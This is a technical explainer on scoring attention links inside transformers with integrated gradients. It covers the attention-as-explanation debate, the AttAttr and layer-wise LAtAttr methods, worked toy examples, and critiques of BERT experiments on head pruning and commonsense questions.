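# Layer-Wise Attention Attribution: Scoring the Links Between Tokens Inside a Transformer

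## Attention links and integrated gradients

Layer-wise attention attribution explains single predictions of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Inside a transformer, information passes between the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) through weighted connections called attention links. The method scores each link in each layer for its effect on the prediction, using integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing a change in a model's output among the quantities that produced it. The weights on the links are easy to read off and plot, and for some years many researchers treated them as explanations. Attention attribution grew out of evidence that the weights were not reliable explanations.

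### How attention works

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, keeping one per token position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with six layers in each half of the model and vectors of 512 numbers.

Attention is the only step in a layer at which positions exchange information. It runs in several parallel units, the heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that position. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j measures how well the two match. The head divides this number by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, and a function known as the softmax turns the results for position i into positive numbers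 that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The attention weight A_ij measures how much position i draws from position j in this head. The connection between the two positions is the attention link (i, j), and the matrix of all the weights is the head's attention map. At position i, the head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i of the map. The layer then concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. In models that generate text, a mask sets every weight on a later position to zero.

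BERT-base, a 2018 language model common in attention research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 128 tokens has 144 attention maps and about 2.4 million links. The weights in each row of a map usually sum to 1, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1 (*Affine-Scaled Attention*, 2026).

A residual connection adds the attention step's input to its output, so the content at a position passes forward even if attention contributes nothing. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. It applies a linear map, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second linear map, and another residual connection adds the block's input to its output. A token can therefore influence the prediction by many routes, some of which bypass the attention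 of any given layer. After a few layers, the vector at position j also carries content from other positions.

### One head on three tokens

This example uses the tokens "It", "was" and "cold", and a head whose keys are four numbers long, so the square root of d is 2. The query at "cold" has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Halving them gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the table. The values are two numbers long to keep the arithmetic short.

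| Link | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), "cold" to "It" | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0.00) | 0.07 |
| (3, 2), "cold" to "was" | 0.245 | (1, 2) | (0.24, 0.49) | 0.55 |
| (3, 3), "cold" to itself | 0.090 | (4, −2) | (0.36, −0.18) | 0.40 |

The head's output at "cold" is the sum of the products, (0.67, 0.31). A heat map of this row would have one dark cell, at "It". Deleting that link while leaving the other two weights unchanged moves the output only to (0.60, 0.31). Deleting the link with the smallest weight, from "cold" to itself, moves the output to (0.31, 0.49).

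The numbers are contrived, but real models contain the same pattern. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. For the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each passage, the rank correlation was −0.69. Larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors, which kept the products small. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The cancellation therefore occurs mostly at special tokens and punctuation, but these tokens receive much of BERT's attention. According to *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, yet changing those weights slightly has almost no effect on BERT's training loss. The paper suggests that the separator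 works as a "no-op". Because each row of weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to add can put its weight on the separator, where it has little effect.

Large language models do something similar with the first token of a text, a pattern known as the attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token also has unusually short value vectors. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that the sink keeps the vectors at different positions from blending too much.

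The length of the weighted vector is probably a better measure than the attention weight, but it only captures what enters the sum in one head. Later layers may amplify, cancel or ignore that contribution, and no quantity computed from a single attention map can show which. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that a small sink value need not be redundant. Most positions draw heavily on the sink, so its value acts as a shared term in all of their outputs, and turning the heads' outputs further toward the direction of that value improved performance.

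### The dispute over attention as explanation

Vaswani and colleagues had mentioned more interpretable models as a "side benefit" of attention, and many people already believed that attention weights explain predictions. In 2019 two groups tested this belief on an older kind of text classifier, in which an attention layer sits on top of an encoder, usually a recurrent network that processes the text token by token.

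Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They found that neither held reliably. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and gradient-based importance averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation; on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, and they found very different weights for many texts. In one negative review, the weight could move from "waste" to "was" with no visible change in the score.

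Some of their results suggest that the recurrent encoder is a cause. When they replaced it with one that processes each word in isolation, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. A recurrent encoder spreads the content of each word over its neighbors, so a weight on position j is no longer a weight on word j. The same problem arises in a transformer above its first layer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker requirement, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They erased vectors by setting their weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and recorded whether the classifier's decision changed. Erasing the top-weighted vector usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one, but in their main models, neither erasure changed the decision on 84 to 90 percent of test documents. They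 then erased vectors one after another, in order of importance, until the decision flipped. Ordering the vectors by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took fewer erasures than ordering them by the weight itself. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight order did. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight, which is closely related to later link scores, often did slightly better still.

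Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but objecting to the altered weights. They argued that a model learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its others, so weights set by hand for one text at a time are weak evidence of what a trained model would do. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Finally, they checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On AG News, a model with all weights fixed to be equal scored 0.960, against 0.964 for the normal one (F1, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 1), so shuffling the weights there unsurprisingly did nothing.

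Wiegreffe and Pinter's most informative experiment gave the attention weights to a simpler model with no access to context. On the diabetes task, which uses hospital records, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original classifier. They then trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. This worked, though the attention differed less from the original than it had in the text-by-text search, and the simple model mostly scored poorly with the resulting weights (0.503 on diabetes).

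The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights carry real information about which tokens are useful. They also confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with substantially different attention, and said this should make anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction cautious. Much of the remaining disagreement was over whether an "explanation" has to be faithful to the computation or only plausible to a reader. Faithfulness is what matters for determining whether a particular link affected a particular output, and the critics of attention had the stronger case on that point. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

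None of the three studies tested a transformer with many layers of attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT-1.3B. In every head of every layer, they added a constant to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, seemed to get worse in the larger one, and changed little overall in OPT. The evidence is incomplete because they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens but looked for its benefits at 40 to 90. Still, the results fit the earlier findings in that learning what a weight does requires looking at how the output responds to it.

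### From gradients to integrated gradients

The gradient of an output F with respect to an input x_i is the rate at which F changes when x_i moves slightly and everything else stays fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient of x_i, and multiplying it by the value of x_i gives that input's contribution to the output. In a neural network, the gradient varies from point to point, and it can be zero at the point of interest even for an input that matters.

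Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example F(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is then flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit if it is scored by the gradient, even though the output would have been 0 at x = 0. This problem, called saturation, is fairly common. A classifier that is 99.9 percent certain is on a similar plateau, where small changes to any one input hardly change the probability.

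Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), is to collect the gradient along the whole way to the input. One picks a reference point x′, which stands for the absence of the input (a black image, say, or embeddings of all zeros for a text), and moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The IG score of input i is its total change times its average gradient along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

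Here α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the input. For min(x, 1) with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the change in x is 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. In this example, four evenly spaced points at x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 have gradients 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give the exact score. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are usually needed.

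The score of 1 is exactly the rise in the output from F(0) to F(2). With several inputs the same holds for the sum of the scores:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. As α grows, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient for x_i. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 shows that the total change in F equals the sum of the IG scores. The network need not be smooth everywhere, so completeness also holds for functions with kinks, like min(x, 1).

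Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if F = min(x₁, x₂), the reference point is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), then x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line, so IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. If one instead raises the inputs one at a time, the second produces the entire increase, and averaging over both orders gives each input 1/2. Both results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective", though they also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Changing the reference point can also change every score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions, and that a score is meaningful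 only together with the reference point and path used to compute it.

For text classifiers, IG is usually applied to the embeddings, and summing the results for each token gives one score per word or word piece. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applies the same integral to BERT's attention weights, a method called AttAttr. The formula hardly changes, but an attention weight differs from an input. It belongs to a pair of positions, the model computes it from vectors that earlier attention has already mixed, and attention in later layers depends on it. Its row also normally sums to 1, so a path that starts with all weights at zero runs through attention maps that the softmax could never produce.

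## Scoring one attention link with integrated gradients

AttAttr scores a link by treating the attention weights as if they were the model's inputs. Hao and colleagues hold the text fixed and write the model's output as a function F of its attention maps. F(A) is the output the model produces when its maps equal A. For head h, the link scores are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

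For a text of n tokens, A_h is the head's n × n attention map, and A is the set of maps for all heads in one layer. The factor α scales every map in A. At α = 0 all attention weights in the layer are zero, and at α = 1 they have their actual values. The gradient ∂F(αA)/∂A_h is also an n × n matrix, whose entry (i, j) measures how fast the output changes with the weight on link (i, j) when the maps are set to αA. The integral averages these gradients from α = 0 to α = 1, and ⊙ multiplies A_h by that average entry by entry. Entry (i, j) of the result is the link score.

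This is the IG formula with the weight A_ij as the input and zero as its reference value. By completeness, the scores of all links in the layer, over all heads, add up to F(A) − F(0). If F is a probability, each score is a share of the change in probability. A positive score means the link raised the output on average along the path, and a negative score means it lowered the output. A link with zero weight always scores zero, even if increasing its weight would change the output a lot. While one layer's maps shrink, the other layers can either recompute their attention or have their maps shrunk too, which is a separate choice.

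The notation is easy to implement incorrectly. The gradient is taken with respect to the scaled attention weight. Differentiating F(αA) with respect to the unscaled weight instead multiplies the result by an extra factor of α, by the chain rule. If the model's output is linear in attention, this mistake would halve every score.

### Computing the scores

As with ordinary IG, an average over m evenly spaced points replaces the integral. If g_ij(α) stands for the gradient of F with respect to the weight on link (i, j) when the maps are at αA, the score of that link is approximately

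$$A_{ij} \cdot \frac{g_{ij}(1/m) + g_{ij}(2/m) + \dots + g_{ij}(1)}{m}$$

Hao and colleagues set m to 20. For one text and one layer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the text as usual and store the attention maps of all heads in the layer.
2. Choose the output F, normally the probability of one class.
3. For each k from 1 to 20, replace the stored maps with k/20 times their values, run the model forward, and backpropagate from F to obtain its gradient with respect to every attention weight in the layer.
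4. Average the 20 gradients for each link.
5. Multiply each average by the link's actual attention weight.

The choice in step 2 determines what the scores measure. Hao and colleagues use the probability of the correct class when they rank heads. Explaining why a model made a particular decision requires the probability of the class it predicted. The two are the same when the model is right. When it is wrong, a link that pushed it toward its mistake will probably score high for the predicted class and low or negative for the correct class.

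One backward pass gives the gradients for all links, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of links. Hao and colleagues report that scoring the links in a 128-token text with BERT-base takes about one second on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. Deleting the links one at a time would take about 2.4 million forward passes, one per link.

Some scores in the last layer are known in advance to be zero. A BERT classifier computes its answer from a single vector, the one at the special classification token at the start of the text. Last-layer attention at any other position updates a vector that the classifier doesn't use, so the gradient and the score for that link are both exactly zero.

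### Attention times gradient

With a single step (m = 1), the only point in the sum is the actual attention, and the score becomes

$$A_h \odot \frac{\partial F(A)}{\partial A_h}$$

This product takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. It estimates how much the output would fall if the weight dropped to zero while the gradient stayed constant.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used a score of this kind to decide which heads a trained model can do without. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ_h, which is normally 1, and took the gradient of the loss L (the error that training minimizes) with respect to it:

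$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here Att_h(x) is the head's output on text x, and the expectation averages over texts. Without the absolute value, positive and negative values from different texts would cancel. Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first and could cut 20 percent of the heads in a translation model and 40 percent in BERT with no noticeable loss.

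Their formula contains the head's output, while Hao and colleagues restate it with the attention map. The two versions match if one adds up the one-step scores of all links in the head. Lowering ξ_h below 1 shrinks every attention weight in the head by the same factor, so at ξ_h = 1

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Links with opposite signs can therefore cancel within a head before the absolute value is taken. The sum also depends on the attention map only through the head's output and its gradient. As *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out, two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar importance scores if their outputs are comparable.

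Later work applies the product to individual links, often in large language models. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scored the links in the 48-layer GPT2-XL as it classified texts after reading one labeled example per class. In the early layers, the label words drew heavily on the examples before them, while in the later layers, the links from the final position to the label words dominated. *METER* (2026) uses almost the same score to trace how evidence in a text reaches the answer a model selects. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) pools gradient-weighted attention over the steps of a model's reasoning, and *GRAF-VLA* (2026) applies gradient-weighted attention to vision-language-action models, which control robots.

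These scores treat signs differently. Wang and colleagues add up the heads and then take the absolute value, *METER* takes the absolute value in each head first, and *GRAF-VLA* sets negative products to zero, so none of the three can show that a link worked against the output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this discards useful information. They replaced the token or image region with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. Raw attention, which has no negative values, was among the worst of the nine methods they tested, and multiplying it by the gradient greatly reduced errors. They tested scores for tokens and image regions, and did not test IG on attention weights.

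### When one step is enough

If the output is linear in the attention weights, the gradient is the same at every α, and the two scores are identical. The three-token head from the earlier example ("It was cold") can illustrate an output that levels off. Suppose the rest of the model drops the first number in the head's output at "cold", multiplies the second by 10 to get u, and turns u into a class probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)). With the actual weights, u is 3.09 and the probability is 0.957. With all weights at zero, u is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

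| Link | Attention weight | Fall in probability if deleted | Attention × gradient | AttAttr score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), "cold" to "It" | 0.665 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 2), "cold" to "was" | 0.245 | 0.815 | 0.203 | 0.722 |
| (3, 3), "cold" to itself | 0.090 | −0.036 | −0.075 | −0.266 |

Both methods give the link with the largest weight a score of zero, which is correct here, and both put the links in the same order. But at 0.957 the logistic curve is nearly flat, so the one-step scores are small and sum to only 0.128. The AttAttr scores sum to 0.457, the whole rise from 0.5. (With 20 steps instead of the exact integral, the score for "was" would be 0.697.)

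Neither score equals the effect of deleting a link. AttAttr comes much closer for "was", but the one-step score is closer for the link from "cold" to itself. This is because deleting that link only moves the output along the flat part of the curve, while the AttAttr score also includes gradients from the steep part near zero attention.

In this example, saturation at the output shrinks all one-step scores on a text by the same factor, so it distorts comparisons across texts but not the ranking of links within one text. With two classes, the one-step score contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The gradient of the usual training loss contains the factor 1 − p, which also shrinks as p approaches 1. If one averages head scores over many texts, as Michel and colleagues do, the texts on which the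 model was unsure or wrong will tend to dominate the average.

Saturation inside the model can also change how the one-step method ranks links within one text. Suppose the output is F = min(5a₁, 1) + a₂, with attention weights a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.3. The first term reaches its ceiling at a₁ = 0.2, so its gradient at 0.6 is zero. The one-step scores are therefore 0 for the first link and 0.3 for the second. On the path from zero, the first link has a gradient of 5 for the first third of the way, which gives it an AttAttr score of 0.6 × 5/3 = 1. The second link still scores 0.3. Deleting the first link would lower the output by 1, so the one-step method gives no score to the more important link. The 20-point sum gives the first link 0.9 instead of 1 because it uses few steps.

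Integration reduces the saturation problem but does not remove it. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the flat stretches of the path contribute disproportionately to IG scores in image classifiers. The output hardly changes along a flat stretch, so completeness forces the contributions from it to add up to almost nothing, but individual inputs can still collect large positive and negative amounts that cancel. Their variant of IG, which mainly uses the steep stretches, was more faithful to the model and less sensitive to noise.

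In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared the one-step product and IG on larger parts of a model, scoring heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them in four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a mask to find the parts that matter most, and it did significantly better than either gradient method. Training a mask takes more work than computing a gradient, but the result suggests that IG is no longer the best available way to find important components. This may not hold for individual attention links, which they did not score.

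### Experiments on BERT

Hao and colleagues tested AttAttr on BERT-base after training it further on four classification tasks. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one text follows from another. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SST-2, whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. BERT-base is small and old by current standards, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

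The first example uses one head and a pair of MNLI sentences that the model labeled as a contradiction. Links involving the separator token had large weights but very small scores. The highest scores went to links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second. This is only one example, but it fits the evidence that attention to the separator is mostly a no-op.

In a larger test, they removed heads from every layer in order of score and, for comparison, in order of mean attention weight. Removing the two top-scored heads in each layer, 24 of the model's 144, caused an extreme drop in accuracy. Removing heads by mean attention had a smaller effect. When they kept only those 24 top-scored heads, accuracy was still nearly 97 percent.

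The last figure looks too good. The unpruned model scored below 93 percent on every class of all four tasks, so removing most of its heads apparently made it more accurate. This is probably because the head scores came from the probability of the correct class. If the researchers ranked the heads separately for each text, the ranking contained information about the right answer, and keeping the top heads meant keeping those that favored it. The same problem could have inflated the drop after removing the top heads. The experiment still shows that the scores identify heads that strongly influence the output, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

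The pruning experiment avoids this problem by using one ranking for all texts. Hao and colleagues define a head's importance as its highest link score on a text, averaged over 200 held-out examples:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(\mathrm{Attr}_h(A))\big]$$

They compared this ranking with one from the one-step method of Michel and colleagues and one based on the loss of accuracy from removing each head alone. AttAttr did much better than the accuracy-based ranking. This may be because heads are often redundant. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, removing a single head made a significant difference for only 8 of 96 encoder heads, and for half of those the translations improved.

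The comparison with the one-step method was closer, and Hao and colleagues describe their own method as "competitive" with it. They single out the gap on MNLI when only 10 percent of heads, about 14, were left. Accuracy was then about 60 percent with AttAttr and about 40 percent with the one-step ranking, which is not far above guessing on a task with three classes.

Integration alone can't be credited with the whole 20-point gap, because the two rankings differ in at least three other ways. AttAttr takes the largest link score in a head, while the one-step method in effect adds up all of them. AttAttr differentiates the probability of the correct class, while the one-step method differentiates the loss. Only the one-step method takes absolute values. Rerunning AttAttr with m = 1 and everything else unchanged would isolate the effect of integration. This should be fairly easy, since the official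 code on GitHub includes scripts for both pruning methods.

Both rankings also share the weakness of scoring the heads only once, in the complete model. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) argue that such scores become outdated during pruning, because removing one head changes the gradients of the others. Two heads that do the same job might both look dispensable until one is removed. Guo and Sheridan recompute their scores, which use the gradients of the query, key and value matrices, after every removal. With about 20 percent of BERT's heads left, their model was 90.08 percent accurate, down from 96.82 percent. They compared their method with random pruning and with a score based on how concentrated a head's attention is, but not with AttAttr.

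Hao and colleagues also compared head scores across tasks. The scores on MNLI, RTE and MRPC correlated strongly, while the heads that mattered for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. They conclude that similar tasks rely on the same heads. Task format could explain part of this pattern, because the first three tasks give the model two texts to compare and SST-2 gives it only one.

Most of this evidence concerns heads, although the method is meant to score links. A head has 16,384 links on a text of 128 tokens, and removing it deletes all of them. If the model then fails, the head mattered, but the failure could be due to links with low scores. Two other studies tested links more directly. Serrano and Smith erased individual attention weights in ranked order, but they used the one-step product and tested older classifiers with a single final attention layer. Wang and colleagues cut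 all links through which label words draw on the preceding text. Cutting them in the first five layers, where such links had high scores, changed the model's answers considerably, while cutting them in the last five made almost no difference. This result supports one-step scores for large groups of links in a deep transformer, but it does not show that the scores rank links within a group correctly or that integration would improve the ranking. Hao and colleagues also found that word patterns taken from high-scoring links could flip the model's predictions when inserted into other texts.

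### Do link scores reveal commonsense knowledge?

*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses link scores to investigate whether BERT answers commonsense questions with relevant knowledge or with accidental word associations. The questions come from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test based on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. For example, ConceptNet connects "bird" with "countryside" through the relation "at location", so "countryside" might be the correct answer to a question about birds. BERT reads the question with each of five candidate answers in turn, scores each combination, and picks the answer with the highest score.

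Cui and colleagues define a commonsense link as the attention link from the answer concept to the question concept. For each head, they found the candidate with the strongest commonsense link and counted how often the model had picked it. Guessing would give 20 percent. They measured strength both by attention weight and by IG scores on the weights, with 20 steps and zero attention as the reference point. For comparison, they repeated the count for links from the answer concept to the classification token. The table gives the averages over the 12 heads in BERT's top layer after training on the task.

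| Links from the answer concept to | Match with the model's choice, by attention weight | By link score |
|---|---|---|
| The question concept | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| The classification token | 18.9% | 29.8% |

The link scores separate the two kinds of link much less clearly than the attention weights do, and in 4 of the 12 heads the comparison links matched the model's choice more often than the commonsense links did. Accuracy was also strongly related to how many top-layer heads had their highest commonsense link score on the correct answer. The model got 10 percent of the questions right when no heads did and 73 percent when five did. When Cui and colleagues removed heads in order of their link scores' performance on this measure, accuracy fell faster if the best heads went first. They conclude that BERT relies on commonsense knowledge to answer the questions.

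The top-layer results are weak support for this conclusion. The model scores a candidate from the vector at the classification token after the last layer. A commonsense link in that layer only updates the vector at the answer concept, which the classifier does not use. Its link score should therefore be zero for every candidate, and the paper's description of the method does not explain why the reported scores vary. The attention weights in the top layer cannot affect the model's choice either, yet they match it 46 percent of the time. Most likely, earlier layers have already related the answer to the question, and both the weight and the choice reflect this.

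In lower layers the link scores can differ from zero, but comparing them between candidates raises another problem. If F is the score the model gives a candidate, completeness means that a high-scoring candidate usually has a larger total to divide among its links, so many of them will tend to score higher whichever words they connect. It would be better to compare the commonsense links with links from the answer concept to unrelated words in the same question. The most direct test would be to delete only the commonsense links below the top layer and see whether the model changes its answer. Cui and colleagues removed whole heads instead.

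## Scaling one layer at a time or all layers together

A link score depends on what the other layers do while the attention in one layer grows from zero to its actual values. The other layers could increase their attention from zero at the same time, keep their attention weights from the original run, or compute new weights from the vectors they receive. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Evaluating Explanations for Reading Comprehension with Realistic Counterfactuals*, argued for computing new weights and called the resulting method layer-wise attention attribution, or LAtAttr.

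Ye and colleagues wanted link scores for models that answer questions about a passage. They describe AttAttr as joint scaling, in which the attention maps of all layers rise from zero together and the model uses these maps instead of computing its own. They object that attention in higher layers depends on attention in lower layers. IG usually scores pixels or tokens, which can be changed independently, but the weights in layer 5 depend on the vectors that layers 1 to 4 produced. Ye and colleagues argue that setting all the weights by hand and taking gradients at the same time may distort the gradients for the lower links.

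A link in layer 1 adds content to the vector at position i. Later layers can pass this content on to the output through their values, MLP blocks and residual connections. The content can also change the queries and keys of later heads, and so which positions those heads draw from. For example, a link in a low layer might add a trace of the first name to the vector at each surname, and a later head might use that trace to find the right person. If the later maps are fixed by hand, the trace can no longer affect which positions the later head attends to, so the link's score leaves out that effect.

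The joint scores are still numerically correct, because the output is a well-defined function of all the maps once they count as inputs, and IG divides the change in output completely among them. But the scores describe a model that receives its attention maps from outside, so a low score for a link is poor evidence that the link could be deleted from the real model.

Joint scaling also affects the links in upper layers, an effect Ye and colleagues do not discuss. When α is small, the lower layers move little information between positions, so the vector at position j in a high layer contains little beyond its own token. The gradient for a link from that position then measures the benefit of passing on a token with almost no context. Scaling only the high layer leaves the lower layers at full strength, so the link carries its normal content at every value of α.

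### How to compute LAtAttr scores

Let A^(ℓ) stand for the attention maps of all heads in layer ℓ. The LAtAttr scores for that layer are

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A^{(\ell)}) = A^{(\ell)} \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/\ell}(\alpha A^{(\ell)})}{\partial A^{(\ell)}}\, d\alpha$$

Here F_{/ℓ}(αA^(ℓ)) is the model's output when the attention maps in layer ℓ equal α times their actual values and the model computes all other attention as usual. As before, the gradient is with respect to the scaled weights. To score a whole model, one stores every layer's attention maps during a normal run, then applies the AttAttr steps to one layer at a time, restoring each layer to normal before the next. While a layer's maps are scaled, each later layer computes its queries, keys and softmax from the vectors that result from the scaling.

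The backward pass must run through the softmax functions of these later layers as well as their values. Code that treats the later attention weights as constants during backpropagation runs without errors but omits the effect that LAtAttr is meant to include.

The layer is a natural unit for this procedure. All heads in a layer compute their weights from the same incoming vectors, so no head in it depends on the output of another. Scaling them together therefore never overwrites a weight that another scaled weight would have changed. (The weights within one row do still depend on each other, because the softmax makes them compete.)

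Ye and colleagues note that LAtAttr does not necessarily satisfy completeness, and they leave its theory aside. Completeness does hold within each layer, because the output depends only on the attention maps in layer ℓ when the text is fixed, the layers below are unchanged, and the layers above are recomputed from layer ℓ's output. The scores in layer ℓ therefore add up to the normal output minus F_{/ℓ}(0), which is the fall in the output when all attention in that layer is switched off and the later layers are recomputed. The sum of these falls across layers need not be meaningful.

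### A toy model with two layers

In a toy model, layer 1 has two links. The first has weight a₁ = 0.6 and carries content that the output needs. The second has weight a₂ = 0.4 and carries none of that content, but it sets the weight b of the only link in layer 2, so b = a₂. The output is a₁ · b = 0.24, and deleting any one of the three links would reduce it to zero.

Joint scaling overwrites b with 0.4α, and the output along the path is 0.24α². The gradient for a₁ is 0.4α, which averages 0.2, so its score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The gradient for b is 0.6α, which averages 0.3, so its score is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The gradient for a₂ is zero at every point, because the inserted value of b replaces the one a₂ would have produced.

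When layer-wise scaling is applied to layer 1, the model recomputes b, which rises from zero with a₂. The output is again 0.24α² and a₁ again scores 0.12, but the gradient for a₂ is now 0.6α, so a₂ also scores 0.12. Scaling layer 2 instead leaves a₁ at 0.6, so the gradient for b is 0.6 along the whole path and b scores 0.24.

| Link | Joint scaling, b overwritten | Layer-wise scaling |
|---|---|---|
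| a₁, layer 1 (carries content) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| a₂, layer 1 (sets b) | 0 | 0.12 |
| b, layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Only the layer-wise form gives credit to a₂, the link that steers later attention. The output would be zero without a₂, so this supports Ye and colleagues' argument.

The layer-wise scores add up to twice the output, because the scores in each of the two layers sum to the full 0.24. In a deeper model the excess can be larger. If an output is the product of 12 independent link weights, one in each of 12 layers, joint scaling gives each link a twelfth of the output, while layer-wise scaling gives each link all of it. The excess is usually smaller in real transformers, because residual connections let much of the content bypass any one layer.

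Scores from different layers are therefore hard to compare. In the toy model, deleting b has the same effect as deleting a₂, but b scores twice as high because it is alone in its layer, while a₂ shares the credit with a₁. Ye and colleagues add scores across layers to get one score for each pair of tokens, so their totals have the same problem.

### Redundant layers

Layer-wise totals can also be too small. Suppose a link in layer 1 and a link in layer 2 carry the same fact to the output, and either is enough. Let their weights be c = 0.5 and d = 0.5, and let the output be min(2c + 2d, 1), which is 1. Scaling c up from zero while d stays at 0.5 leaves the output at 1 along the whole path, so c scores 0, and so does d when the roles are swapped. The layer-wise scores add up to 0, even though removing both links would drop the output from 1 to 0. Scaling both links together gives each a score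 of 0.5.

This matters because transformers contain a lot of redundancy, as the head-pruning results showed. LAtAttr handles redundancy inside a layer, where the duplicate links shrink together, but it can miss links that have a backup in another layer. Joint scaling is better at catching those links. The toy examples can't show whether missed steering or missed backups are more common in practice.

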